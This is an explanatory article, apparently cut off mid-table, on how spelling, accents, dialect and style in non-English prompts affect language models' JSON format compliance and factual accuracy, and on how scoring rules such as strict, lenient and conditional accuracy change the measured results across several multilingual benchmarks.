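# How wording, spelling and style in non-English prompts affect the format and factual accuracy of language model output

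## What is surface variation in a prompt, and what can it change in the reply?

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a user's text, called the *prompt*. People write the same request in different ways. They make typing errors, leave out accents, use slang or a regional dialect, or type Hindi in Latin letters. *Surface variation* is any such change in how a prompt is written that leaves the request the same, and each version of the prompt is a *variant*. Surface variation can affect whether the reply keeps to a required format and whether its content is correct.

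Take a Spanish speaker who needs the population of Seville in a form that a computer program can read.

| Variant | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Formal | Por favor, indíqueme cuál es la población de Sevilla. Responda únicamente con un objeto JSON con los campos "ciudad" y "habitantes". |
| Casual | oye, dime cuánta gente vive en Sevilla, solo un JSON con "ciudad" y "habitantes", porfa |
| Formal, no accents | Por favor, indiqueme cual es la poblacion de Sevilla. Responda unicamente con un objeto JSON con los campos "ciudad" y "habitantes". |

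All three ask how many people live in the city, and all three want the answer as a JSON object with the fields "ciudad" (city) and "habitantes" (inhabitants). JSON is a plain-text notation for data: curly brackets enclose a list of named fields, each with its value. Seville has about 685,000 inhabitants. Format and fact can each come out right or wrong, which gives four possible results:

| | Fact right | Fact wrong |
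|---|---|---|
| **Format right** | {"ciudad": "Sevilla", "habitantes": 685000} | {"ciudad": "Sevilla", "habitantes": 1950000} |
| **Format wrong** | Sevilla tiene unos 685.000 habitantes. | Sevilla tiene unos 1.950.000 habitantes. |

The wrong figure here is roughly the population of the whole province. A program that expects JSON stops with an error if the model replies with a true sentence in Spanish, but it accepts a well-formed object containing the province's figure. Spanish uses a point to separate thousands, so the model may write 685.000 inside the object. The JSON is then valid, but the program reads the city's population as 685. Whether that is a failure of format or of fact depends on the counting rules.

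A *schema* is a machine-readable description of the fields an output must have, with their types and permitted values. *Format compliance* is the share of outputs that pass a stated check for the required format.

The format requirement often comes from a developer rather than the user. Developers put standing instructions in a *system prompt*, which the model receives before the user's message. *University of Amsterdam at the CLEF 2025 Eloquent Track* (Sotic and Kamps, 2025) includes a typical system prompt, which instructs the model to compare two questions and return only one JSON object with two keys, an identifier and a score from 0 to 5.

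A missing accent can matter to a model because the model receives *tokens* rather than letters. Tokens are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary, and a component called the tokenizer cuts the text into them. Frequent words usually get their own token and rare ones are split into pieces, so an unusual spelling can give the model quite a different sequence. In an example from *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" (day count) contained a spacing error, and the Llama 3.2 tokenizer split it into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı". The fragment "ay" happens to be the Turkish word for month.

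### Kinds of surface variation

| Kind | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | Wrong, missing or extra characters | French "sous-groume" for "sous-groupe" |
| Missing accents and apostrophes | Marks that the standard spelling requires | French "ecole" for "école", "jai" for "j'ai" |
| Script | The writing system; *romanisation* is the use of Latin letters in place of the usual script | Chinese in Pinyin, Farsi in Latin letters |
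| Code-mixing | Words of two languages in one sentence | Hindi with an English noun: "Jaipur ki population kitni hai?" |
| Dialect | The regional variety of the language | Levantine Arabic "biddi ishtighil" for standard "awaddu al-ʿamal" (I would like to work) |
| Register | The level of formality or the social stance, such as commanding, deferential or casual | Swedish "käka" for "äta" (eat) |
| Rewording | The choice and order of words | "How many people live in Seville?" for "What is the population of Seville?" |

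The French examples come from *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026). The Arabic and Swedish examples come from test items published online by the ELOQUENT lab (2024), a series of shared tests for language models. In real messages, the kinds of variation overlap. For example, the Hindi question in the table is both romanised and code-mixed.

Any kind of surface variation can also change a prompt's meaning, in which case a different reply is not a fault. Rewording is the most likely to do this. Sahlgren, Karlgren and colleagues (2024), in *ELOQUENT 2024*, had five models explain the rules of football to someone who plays with "college" friends or with "university" friends. Every model except GPT-4-turbo gave the rules of American football for "college" and of soccer for "university", which is arguably a sensible reading of the two words. The Arabic versions of the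 item are not ambiguous, because the standard Arabic term, "kurat al-qadam", means soccer. A pair of variants that works as a test in English may therefore test nothing once translated. Another item in the same set swapped "ptsd" for "adhd" in a request for advice, and all five models scored 1 out of 5 for consistency, the lowest average of any item. A low score is desirable here because the two conditions call for different advice.

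Accents can also distinguish words. Spanish "papa" is a potato and "papá" is a father; French "ou" is "or" and "où" is "where". Yu and colleagues excluded a predefined list of such words when they stripped accents from French test questions, and they left numbers and key task words unchanged. Two language models then screened the edited questions, and three people with at least upper-intermediate French reviewed a sample. Removing accents can also alter a format requirement. If the Seville prompt had named its field "población", removing the accents would have changed the schema, and a strict program would have rejected a reply that followed the edited prompt exactly.

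Context usually makes light typing errors easy to correct, but not heavy ones. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026), a study of English prompts, treats the heaviest of its three levels of artificial typing errors as a stress test because so many errors may hide information the task needs. In Japanese, a single wrong character can also hide such information. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) attributes a substantial loss of accuracy to replaced characters that obscured the intended meaning.

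Register and dialect seldom change what the user asks for, but they do carry information about the user, and some adjustment to that information is welcome. Karlgren, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Overview and Joint Report of the Robustness and Consistency Task*, point out that people adapt their speech to their listeners and that models should do the same, but it becomes a problem when the content changes along with the tone. For the Seville request, the fields and the number should be the same whether the user wrote "por favor" or "porfa".

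### Language effect, variation effect and interaction

A casual Vietnamese prompt that does worse than a formal English one differs from it in both language and style. The *language effect* is the difference in results between the same prompt in two languages, and the *variation effect* is the difference between two variants of a prompt in the same language. The scores below are invented percentages of correct replies.

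| Invented scores | Clean spelling | With typing errors | Variation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94 | 92 | −2 |
| Vietnamese | 86 | 76 | −10 |
| Language effect | −8 | −16 | |

Typing errors lower the score by 2 points in English and 10 in Vietnamese. This 8-point difference is the *interaction*, the extra harm a variation does in one language compared with another. The 18-point gap between clean English (94) and error-ridden Vietnamese (76) therefore has three parts: 8 points from the language effect on clean text, 2 from the effect that typing errors also have in English, and 8 from the interaction. Somebody who compared only those two scores might attribute all 18 points to the language. Separating the three parts requires all four cells of the table, which a study lacks if it tests variants in only one language, or only one variant in many languages.

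The size of an interaction, and even its existence, can depend on the scale. Suppose typing errors take one language from 90 to 81 and another from 50 to 45. In points the first language loses more (9 against 5), but each has lost a tenth of its score. Altıntaş and colleagues use the proportional measure:

relative drop = (accuracy on clean text − accuracy on altered text) / accuracy on clean text

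They trained fourteen small models, of about a billion parameters each, that differed only in their tokenizers, and tested them on simple questions in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. Noise such as typing errors, lost spaces and scanning mistakes reduced accuracy by a relative average of 0.15 in English and 0.21 in the other languages. The effect of noise thus depended on the language, an interaction that the fragmented Turkish phrase could help explain. But spelling and grammar mistakes reduced accuracy slightly more in English (0.11) than in the other languages (0.08), and the model with the tokenizer of BLOOM, an older multilingual model, lost 0.18 to noise in both groups. Native speakers also created the alterations separately for each language, so a "typical" error in Turkish may differ in severity from one in English.

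*PILAPS* (2026), a bilingual benchmark of how well models infer what a speaker implies, tested three wordings of its prompts. Averaged over all prompting methods, wording had no detectable effect on accuracy, and there was no sign that it mattered more in one language than in the other (p = .75). Accuracy differed by at most 0.26 percentage points across the three wordings with plain prompts, and by about 1.5 points with prompts for step-by-step reasoning. These results do not contradict *TokSuite*, because rewording a clean prompt is a milder change than damaging its spelling.

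### The same prompt can give different replies

A *flip* is an item that a model answers correctly under one variant and incorrectly under another. Yu and colleagues show one on a French multiple-choice question whose answer is 30,000/10/10. Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, chose the correct option, 300, at the lighter level of accent removal. The heavier level added one more edit but left the numbers and options unchanged, and the model chose a wrong one.

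In that study the researchers computed the model's probability for each option directly, so chance played little part. Chance matters more in most applications, where the model writes its reply. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and the software draws one at random, which is called *sampling*. The same prompt can therefore produce different replies. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token.

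Even at temperature 0, a commercial service's replies to the same prompt vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this mainly to server load. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add up numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A tiny difference can change which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the reply follows from that choice. Thinking Machines sent 1,000 identical requests to a version of Qwen3-235B and got 80 different replies, according to the blog post *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*. The replies agreed for the first 102 tokens and then diverged. *Understanding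 and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, whose long chains of thought before the answer give an early difference more room to grow.

A flip between two variants may thus be one that rerunning the first variant would also have produced. *Drift* is a systematic change in format compliance or accuracy between variants, beyond what repeating the same prompt produces. Suppose the formal Seville prompt yields valid JSON between 88 and 93 times in every hundred runs. If a casual variant yields it 90 times, that is within the normal range and isn't drift. A result of 70 almost certainly is drift, and statistical tests can be used for the cases in between.

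### The ELOQUENT task

The Robustness and Consistency task of the ELOQUENT lab was an early shared effort to study surface variation. The lab is part of CLEF, a European conference where organisers publish test material and research teams run their own systems on it. The lab's *Robustness and Consistency* (2025) defines a robust system as one whose output stays functionally the same when the prompt varies in ways that do not change its meaning.

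The first edition, in 2024, came closest to the subject. Its 15 items varied in formality, politeness, dialect and wording, with versions in English, Swedish, Finnish, Greek and Arabic. One Finnish item asks for help with a job application in careful standard Finnish and again in colloquial Finnish with swearing. But only four of the 29 registered teams took part, only one submission used the non-English items, and Sahlgren and colleagues reported results only for English. GPT-4-turbo judged how similar the replies were, on a scale from 0 to 5, but it was also one of the models tested, and it ranked first. A request for a notice-board advertisement, written in neutral, effusive and dialect English, scored highest, with scores between 3 and 5 for all five models.

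In 2025 the organisers turned to differences between languages. Karlgren and colleagues describe 18 items in 15 languages, mostly requests for personal advice and questions about values and culture. Forty-one teams registered and again four took part, submitting 35 runs in total. Only the University of Amsterdam's team varied style. Sotic and Kamps rewrote the English prompts in nine styles and gave them to GPT-4.1. They used only English because they weren't native speakers of the other languages and did not trust machine translation to preserve the meaning.

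Four of the nine styles (aggressive, polite, conversational and jargon-heavy) are surface variation in the sense used here. Others, such as an instruction to reason step by step, change what the prompt asks the model to do. GPT-4.1 also served as judge, first of the prompts and then of the replies:

| Style | Similarity of prompt to original (0–5) | Similarity of reply to original reply (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
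| Aggressive | 5.00 | 3.39 |
| Polite | 4.89 | 3.50 |
| Conversational | 4.83 | 3.39 |
| Technical jargon | 4.28 | 3.11 |

The judge found the aggressive prompts identical in meaning to the originals, yet the replies to the two versions overlapped only in part. Sotic and Kamps report no score for two replies to the same original prompt, so sampling, rather than tone, could account for much of the gap. They also warn that a model judging its own replies may be biased.

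They also closely read the replies to one prompt, which asked for a ranking of six societal values. The aggressive variant got a reordered list with no explanations. The polite one got a discussion of several possible priorities and no single ranking. This is close to a format failure, but it is only one reply to one prompt. The experiment could not measure accuracy, since questions such as whether honesty matters more than politeness have no correct answer. It also did not test compliance with a schema, and it could not show an interaction because it used only English.

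The 2026 edition, the ELOQUENT lab's *Cultural Robustness and Diversity*, moves further from style. It covers 22 languages, with 101 questions per language that name no country and 4,140 that name one. For example, a model scores well if its breakfast suggestions differ between languages when the question names no country, but agree when the question says the family lives in Austria. Every prompt asks for a one-sentence answer, but the scores measure only how much the answers vary.

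*Polyglots or Multitudes* shows that prompt variants can be tested across languages on a large scale. It gave more than thirty models human-translated survey questions in eight European languages, and changed the order of the answer options, the symbols that label them and the last character of the prompt. Consistency varied greatly from question to question. The questions were about values and have no correct answer, so the results don't measure factual accuracy.

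## How are format failures counted and kept apart from wrong answers?

A scoring program must find the answer in each reply before grading it. If it can't, it may count the reply as wrong, leave it out, or search the text by other means. Studies differ in which method they use, and the same set of replies can show a large drop in accuracy or almost none depending on that choice.

### The checks, in order

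Suppose that a developer's schema requires a city and its population under the English field names "city" and "population", and that the user writes in Spanish. A scoring program can put each reply through five checks:

1. Does the output parse? An output from which the program cannot read an answer is a *parse failure*.
2. Are the keys right? The keys are the field names, and the program compares them letter by letter.
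3. Are the types and values permitted? A schema may require a whole number, for example, or one label from a fixed list.
4. Is there text around the object? A strict program rejects such a reply at the first check, because a greeting is not JSON. A tolerant program cuts out the object and carries on, and its author has to decide whether the greeting counts as a failure.
5. Is the content correct?

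| Failure | Example | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Code fence | Three backticks and the word "json", then the correct object, then three more backticks | Parsing, or surrounding text |
| Preamble | Claro, aquí tienes: {"city": "Sevilla", "population": 685000} | Parsing, or surrounding text |
| Truncation | {"city": "Sevilla", "popul | Parsing |
| Translated keys | {"ciudad": "Sevilla", "población": 685000} | Keys |
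| Wrong type | {"city": "Sevilla", "population": "unos 685.000"} | Types and values |
| Damaged character | {"city": "M?laga", "population": 590000} | Parsing, or content |
| Wrong fact | {"city": "Sevilla", "population": 1950000} | Content |

Code fences are markup that chat interfaces use to display code. Truncation happens when a reply reaches its length limit. The question mark in "M?laga" stands for the replacement character that software inserts when it cannot decode a letter.

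The number 685.000, written with a Spanish thousands point, passes the first four checks because the JSON Schema standard treats a number with only zeros after the point as a whole number, here 685. The reply therefore counts as a wrong fact. If the schema also set a minimum population of, say, 1,000, the same reply would count as a format failure.

*Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026) describes several of these failures in a word-guessing game for Android phones. The game ran one of two small models, Gemma 4 E2B or Qwen3 0.6B, on the phone itself, and players could choose Portuguese, English or Spanish. Most early replies contained code fences, and 20–30% of replies still did after the prompt forbade them. The models also translated keys. One reply had "palabra" (Spanish for "word") and "dicas" (Portuguese for "hints") where the program expected "word" and "hints". Oliveira attributes this to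 the models applying the instruction about the output language to the field names as well. Fewer than 5% of replies contained damaged characters, but these made the app's parser reject otherwise valid replies. These are one developer's rough figures from five days of work.

Oliveira's remedy was a five-step parser. It removes replacement characters, strips code fences, tries to read the result as JSON, searches any surrounding text for an object, and finally ignores the key names and infers each field from its value. In that last step, it treats a list of texts as the hints and a short text as the word. With Qwen3 0.6B, about 15–20% of the successful parses needed this step. Inferring fields from their values works only because the fields look different. If an object held a country and its capital under unfamiliar keys, the parser could not distinguish them.

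Each step added to such a parser raises measured format compliance without any change in the model, so a compliance figure means little unless the study describes its parser. Larger schemas also make a fully correct object less likely. Oliveira calculates that if each field independently has an 85% chance of being right, an object with two fields is entirely right 72% of the time and one with seven fields 32%.

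### Valid JSON with wrong values

A reply can pass every format check and still be wrong. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and asked for the answer as JSON. Their program checked that the reply parsed and matched the schema, then compared each value with a reference answer. On 5,000 records from Wikipedia-based questions, GPT-5.4 matched the schema 99.97% of the time, but only 48.6% of its replies were right in every value. GLM-4.7 had the highest share of correct individual values, 83.0%. (The percentages give more weight to records with complex schemas. The researchers' company also has a model among the 21.)

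The errors are easy to overlook. In one record, the source text supported the occupations "country music artist" and "composer", but a model returned "American country music artist" and "composer". In another, from a meeting transcript, the target market was people aged 15 to 35, but a model wrote "25 to 35". Both objects are valid JSON with the right keys and types, so only a comparison with the source reveals the mistakes. Constrained decoding, which stops a model from producing tokens that the schema rules out, would not have prevented either.

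Some values counted as wrong are right in substance, because the comparison requires an exact match. "United States" scores zero when the reference is "American", and so does a correct list in a different order. An answer in the user's language would also score zero if the reference were in English.

### Three scores for the same replies

*Strict scoring* counts a correct answer only if it is in the required format. *Lenient scoring* also accepts a correct answer found elsewhere in the output. *Conditional accuracy* is the share of correct answers among the outputs that could be parsed. In the invented example below, a model answers 100 questions in a formal and a casual variant.

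| Invented results for 100 questions | Formal | Casual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that parse | 98 | 90 | −8 |
| Parsed and correct | 69 | 63 | −6 |
| Unparsed, but lenient reading finds a correct answer | 1 | 6 | +5 |
| Strict score | 69% | 63% | −6 |
| Lenient score | 70% | 69% | −1 |
| Conditional accuracy | 70.4% | 70.0% | −0.4 |

Did accuracy fall when the user wrote casually? By strict scoring it fell by 6 points, by lenient scoring by 1, and among parsed outputs it hardly moved. The scores are linked by a simple product:

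strict score = share of outputs that parse × conditional accuracy

For the casual variant, the strict score is 0.90 × 70.0% = 63%. With the formal variant's conditional accuracy of 70.4%, it would have been 63.4%, so format failures account for 5.6 of the 6 points lost. Someone who saw only the strict scores might conclude that the model knows less when people address it casually. The lenient scores alone would not show the eight additional replies that the developer's program rejects.

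Conditional accuracy can also mislead, because the outputs that parse may not be typical. In tests by Singh and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, got 69.3% of values right on text, against 82.5% for GPT-5.4. But GPT-OSS-20B matched the schema in only 85.8% of cases, and each failure scored zero for all its values. Dividing each model's score by its pass rate gives 80.8% for GPT-OSS-20B and 82.6% for GPT-5.4, which suggests that most of the 13-point gap comes from format failures. However, if GPT-OSS-20B tended to break the format on harder records, the 80.8% figure overstates its accuracy.

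### An audit of one model's unreadable replies

A study can measure that kind of selection if it recovers the unparsed answers. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *EHR-BENCH*, tested twelve models on recruitment tasks with Chinese prompts. In one task, the model read a CV and a job description and returned a JSON object containing an analysis and a verdict on whether the two fit. The parser was fairly tolerant. It tried the contents of any code fence, then the whole reply, then everything from the first opening bracket to the last closing one. Eleven models produced readable JSON in 97.8–100% of cases, while MiniMax-M3 did so in 298 of 872.

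The researchers then used a text pattern to search MiniMax-M3's replies for the verdict, whether or not the JSON was valid. They found exactly one verdict in each of the 872 replies, and 611 verdicts were right.

| MiniMax-M3 on the fit task | Right | Out of | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 237 | 872 | 27.2% |
| Lenient (pattern search) | 611 | 872 | 70.1% |
| Conditional (parsed outputs only) | 237 | 298 | 79.5% |

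The conditional figure, 79.5%, is the highest of the three here. If the search extracts the same verdicts as the parser where both work, 374 of the 574 unparsed replies (65%) were right. The parsed replies were therefore right more often than the rest, so the conditional figure overstates the model's overall accuracy.

The choice of score also changes the ranking. Under strict scoring, MiniMax-M3 ranked last of the twelve models on verdicts, by more than 30 points. With its lenient score it would be ninth, and would stay ninth even if a search recovered a correct verdict from every unparsed reply of the three models behind it. But a recruitment system that needs the JSON could not use 574 of its 872 replies. Yang and colleagues tested only one version of each prompt, all in Chinese, so the audit shows how much a scoring rule can matter but cannot measure the effect of language or style.

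In another task from the same benchmark, a response could be valid JSON and still fail the format. The model had to rank a list of jobs for a candidate and include every job exactly once. A list that omitted or repeated a job scored zero. GLM-5.3 made this error in 43 of 361 lists and scored 84.9 out of 100, compared with 97.2 for Claude Opus 5. Without those 43 lists, GLM-5.3's score would be about 96.4.

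Scorers can also replace an unreadable answer with a default. In a third recruitment task, a yes-or-no judgement of fit, the scoring program counted an unreadable answer as "no", which is correct whenever the candidate was unsuitable. The score is the average of the share of suitable candidates the model accepts and the share of unsuitable ones it rejects, so a model that produced only unreadable text would get 50%.

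### Unreadable, or read and wrongly rejected?

Even a scorer that finds the answer can misjudge it. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, asked 36 open models to end their replies with "Final answer:" and the answer, on 15 English tasks. A program extracted the answer and compared it with the reference. To find out how often the program was wrong, the researchers had another language model judge every reply, and human annotators agreed with that model 97.5% of the time on a sample. They could then split the accuracy lost to rigid scoring into two parts:

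| Model and task type | Points lost because the program could not extract the answer | Points lost because it rejected a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, free-form mathematics | 29.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen-3 32B, free-form mathematics | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B, answers from a passage | 0.0 | 28.7 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | 0.5 | 23.3 |

A model's parse-failure rate doesn't determine how much accuracy it loses to those failures. In mathematics, more than 60% of Llama-3 70B's replies couldn't be parsed, and it lost 29 points as a result, so nearly half of those replies must have been right. About 20% of Qwen-3 32B's replies couldn't be parsed, but it lost only 2.6 points, so most of those replies were wrong. One possible reason is the limit of 2,048 tokens per reply, which would cut off a long calculation before it reached any answer.

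Gemma-3 27B followed the format almost perfectly when it answered from a passage but still lost 28.7 points, because its answers were often longer than the reference and the comparison program rejected them. Lenient scoring that rescores only unparsed replies would miss these cases. On the passage tasks, using the researchers' own trained judge only when extraction failed raised the share of correctly scored replies from 73.0% to 75.2%, while using it for every reply raised the share to 89.2%.

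Surface variation in prompts could cause the same kind of loss. If a casual prompt leads a model to answer "unos 685.000, más o menos" inside the correct field, a program that expects "685000" will count the answer as a factual error.

### Parse failures by language

Whether a parser can read a model's output may depend on the language of the prompt. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (Katzy, Huang and colleagues, 2026), eight models judged the quality of machine-written code comments in English, Dutch, Polish, Greek and Chinese. They had to return JSON with a list of any errors and an overall rating. The researchers translated the entire prompt into each language, including the field names, and their parser mapped the names back to English. Translated field names were therefore correct in this study, although they counted as failures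 in Oliveira's game.

They tried four ways of prompting: a plain prompt with warnings against common biases, a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, detailed criteria for each type of error, and a series of seven separate calls that each covered a few types. Parse failures came from malformed JSON, from endless repetition that ran into the length limit, and from refusals that ignored the schema. Most models seldom failed, but there were exceptions:

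| Judge model | Result |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Over 20% of outputs unreadable |
| LongCat Flash Chat | More failures with step-by-step reasoning in every language |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Almost no failures in most settings, but many with step-by-step reasoning in Greek |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, step-by-step reasoning | Valid but empty JSON in over 60% of Polish and over 80% of Dutch replies |

For Qwen3-VL-235B, the effect of the prompting method depended on the language, so testing only in English or only with plain prompts would have made the model look reliable. A program that only checks whether the output parses would record the empty replies as successes. Each language had its own set of comments, so some of the differences between languages may come from the comments.

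Unreadable replies were far rarer in *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), which covers 30 languages and more than 50 models. In one of its tasks, the model must say whether a sentence contains a grammar or spelling mistake. The instruction is in English and requires exactly one word, "Yes" or "No". The program accepts any reply that begins with either word and passes the others to a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which classifies them as yes or no. Fewer than 2% of replies needed this second step. The researchers checked about 50 of these classifications per language and found no mistakes.

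Fewer than 0.03% of replies remained unreadable, all of them empty, and the researchers scored them as wrong. Basque accounted for 34% of these, about ten times the 3% each language would have if they were spread evenly. Icelandic, Albanian and Fijian accounted for about 9% each. Even in Basque, at most about 3 in every 1,000 replies were unreadable.

The difference from the code-comment study is probably due more to the task than to the languages. One English word is much easier to get right than a nested object with translated field names, and the M-GATE instructions were always in English. Burkert and colleagues chose English partly because parse failures increased in their tests when instructions in the target language asked for an English answer. They don't report the size of the increase.

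### Scoring by the probability of fixed options

One way to avoid format failures altogether is not to let the model write a reply. For a multiple-choice question, the scoring program can feed the prompt to the model and read off the probability that the model assigns to each option as the continuation. It then takes the most probable option as the answer:

chosen answer = the option with the highest P(option | prompt)

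Yu and colleagues studied missing French accents using a method that produces no text to parse, so no reply could break the format. Any change they found was therefore in which answer the model chose.

The drawback is that the model's most probable option may differ from the answer it would have written. Suppose a model gives "The" a 90% probability of being the first word of its reply, "A" 5% and "B" 3%. The program picks A, the more probable of the two letters, even though the full reply might have been "The correct option is B". The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

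Comparing sentence probabilities may also work less well outside English. Burkert and colleagues cite a preliminary Mandarin experiment by Hu and Levy in which models had to pick the better of two sentences. Comparing their probabilities gave an accuracy of about 0.6, while asking the models directly gave about 0.8. Hu and Levy suspected that models trained mainly on English estimate probabilities poorly for Chinese sentences without context.

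### Is prompt sensitivity an artefact of scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that many reports of models being sensitive to prompt wording may reflect rigid scoring, which can create a drop in accuracy. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six English benchmarks. For each benchmark they used 12 templates, which differed in how they worded the instructions, labelled the options and asked for the answer. They scored the replies first with the usual rule-based methods, where these existed, and then with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge that compared each reply with the correct answer.

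In the most striking case, the accuracy of Gemma-2 9B, a small open model, on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template when scored by rules. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points with rule-based scoring and half a point with the judge. The ranking of the four open models was also much more stable with the judge. The average correlation between rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave nearly the same results.

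Hua and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to rigid programs that fail to recognise correct answers. That can't explain the gap for Gemma-2, because their rule-based method for multiple-choice questions compared option probabilities and involved no written answer. The result shows that a model's option probabilities can depend heavily on the template while its written answers hardly do. This is a reason for caution about any study that measures the effects of variation through option probabilities alone.

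A judge is not always necessary. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the rule-based program simplified mathematical expressions and recognised equivalent ones, and the ranking of models was as stable with it as with the judge (0.96 for both). The problem is therefore crude rules more than the use of rules in general.

Stable averages can also hide changes in individual answers. Human annotators checked one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, with all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. The share was 48% on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. For Gemma-2 on the school science questions it was 14%, or 7 of the 50. The model's average accuracy there barely moved, evidently because changes from right to wrong cancelled changes from wrong to right. A developer comparing models can ignore these changes,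 but they matter to a person asking one of those seven questions, since whether they get a right answer depends on the template.

The experiment also used only templates in correct English and left the questions unchanged, so the results do not show how typing errors, missing accents, dialect or other languages affect model output.

Format failures still matter when a program has to use the output. A judge that reads for meaning gives credit for a correct answer in a malformed object, which is the right way to measure what a model knows or how well it serves a person who will read the reply. But a program that needs the population of Seville as a number cannot use the malformed object at all. The strict score is the relevant one for that purpose, and a casual prompt that lowers it from 69% to 63% does real damage even if the model's knowledge is intact.

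Using judges outside English has its own difficulties. In the study by Katzy and colleagues, where judges rated code comments, the best judges' agreement with human experts was 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but no judge reached 0.3 in Chinese. Rating code comments is harder than comparing an answer with a reference, so agreement may be higher on factual questions. Judges can also fail to return a verdict in a readable format. This happened in fewer than 0.2% of judge calls in M-GATE's translation task, where the judges compared two English texts, but in more than 20% of gpt-oss-20b's calls on the code comments.

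## Do models keep to a required format less well when addressed in other languages than English?

Large models follow format instructions nearly as well in Spanish, Chinese or Korean as in English, while the smallest models can lose almost a quarter of their score. Tool calls break more easily, because a model may pick the right function but fill it with values in a language the software does not accept. Most of the evidence concerns widely used languages, and there is little on languages such as Igbo or Basque.

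### Constraints that a program can check

Many multilingual tests of format build on IFEval (Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a set of English prompts with *verifiable constraints*, meaning constraints that a short program can check. A prompt might ask for an essay about Seville in at least 300 words, all in lower case, with the word "river" in it. The program can check these three requirements without a person or model judging the reply, but it does not measure the quality of the essay.

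Such programs rely on assumptions about writing that don't hold in every language. Japanese has no capital letters, so every Japanese reply would pass a lower-case check. It also has no spaces between words. A program that counts words by splitting at spaces would count six in "Tokyo is the capital of Japan" but one in the Japanese equivalent, "東京は日本の首都です". If a prompt required 300 words, the program would reject almost any Japanese essay. Hindi sentences traditionally end with a vertical stroke, which a check for full stops would miss. If researchers translate the prompts but keep the English checks, their code may create an apparent difference between languages.

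*M-IFEval* (Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to French, Japanese and Spanish. A native speaker of each language reviewed the original constraints, and the team dropped those on word count and letter case for Japanese. The native speakers then added constraints specific to their language. A response might have to avoid accents or use the informal "tu" in French, include a certain number of ñ's in Spanish, or avoid the katakana script in Japanese. The benchmark has 235 prompts in French, 172 in Japanese and 115 in Spanish.

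They tested eight models of 2024, including GPT-4o, o1 and three Claude models. These are the averages over the eight, as percentages of constraints met under strict scoring:

| | English (IFEval) | Spanish | French | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All constraints | 85.5 | 87.4 | 86.0 | 70.3 |
| Language-specific constraints only | – | 62.0 | 82.1 | 57.1 |

Scores are slightly higher in Spanish and French than in English, and 15 points lower in Japanese. But the prompts and constraints differ between languages, so these gaps may reflect the difficulty of the test as well as the language. For o1, the language-specific constraints explain most of the Japanese gap. It met 86.7% of the constraints in English and 75.7% in Japanese, but 84.8% of the Japanese constraints that came from IFEval. Claude Sonnet met 88.1%, 77.0% and 81.2% respectively, so a larger gap remains.

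The ten constraints with the lowest scores were all language-specific. Averaged over the models, compliance was 60.2% when the prompt forbade "œ" or "ç", 14.3% when it forbade katakana, and zero when it specified how often "ñ" should occur. Dussolle and colleagues contrast this with high scores in English for prompts such as one asking for the letter "c" at least 60 times. The comparison is uneven, since using "ñ" exactly five times is harder than reaching a minimum. Models also process tokens rather than letters, which makes counting letters difficult in any language. The models did well, though, at adding accents to French text and using the right question marks in Spanish. Few applications need exactly five ñ's, so the low scores are weak evidence about whether a Spanish prompt would yield valid JSON.

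### Changing only the language of the instruction

A cleaner test keeps the task fixed and changes only the language of the request. *IFMTBench* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this with translation. For example, a model might be asked to translate marketing text from English into Japanese and keep its HTML markup intact. The source text, target language and markup stay the same, while the instruction is written in Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Korean or Spanish, so any change in the score comes from the instruction.

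The benchmark has 4,506 items with one constraint and 2,838 with several. Five kinds of constraint are pass-or-fail:

- the translation uses the terms in a given glossary;
- JSON, HTML, CSV or Markdown keeps its structure and field names;
- separators and placeholders stay as they are;
- pieces of code stay untranslated;
- the tags around protected text stay in place.

Programs check these, and a language model takes a second look at glossary failures, since a term may correctly appear in an inflected form. Another two kinds, style and consistency with background information, receive a score from 0 to 1 from a model acting as judge. The score for an item is

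item score = (product of the pass-or-fail results) × (average of the judged scores)

A reply that keeps the JSON structure, uses the glossary and gets 0.8 for style scores 1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. The same reply with one field name translated scores 0 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.

Sun and colleagues evaluated 15 models and reported scores by instruction language for 14 of them. The table below shows some of the results for single constraints, with the average of all 14 models in the last row.

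| Model | English | Chinese | German | Spanish | French | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
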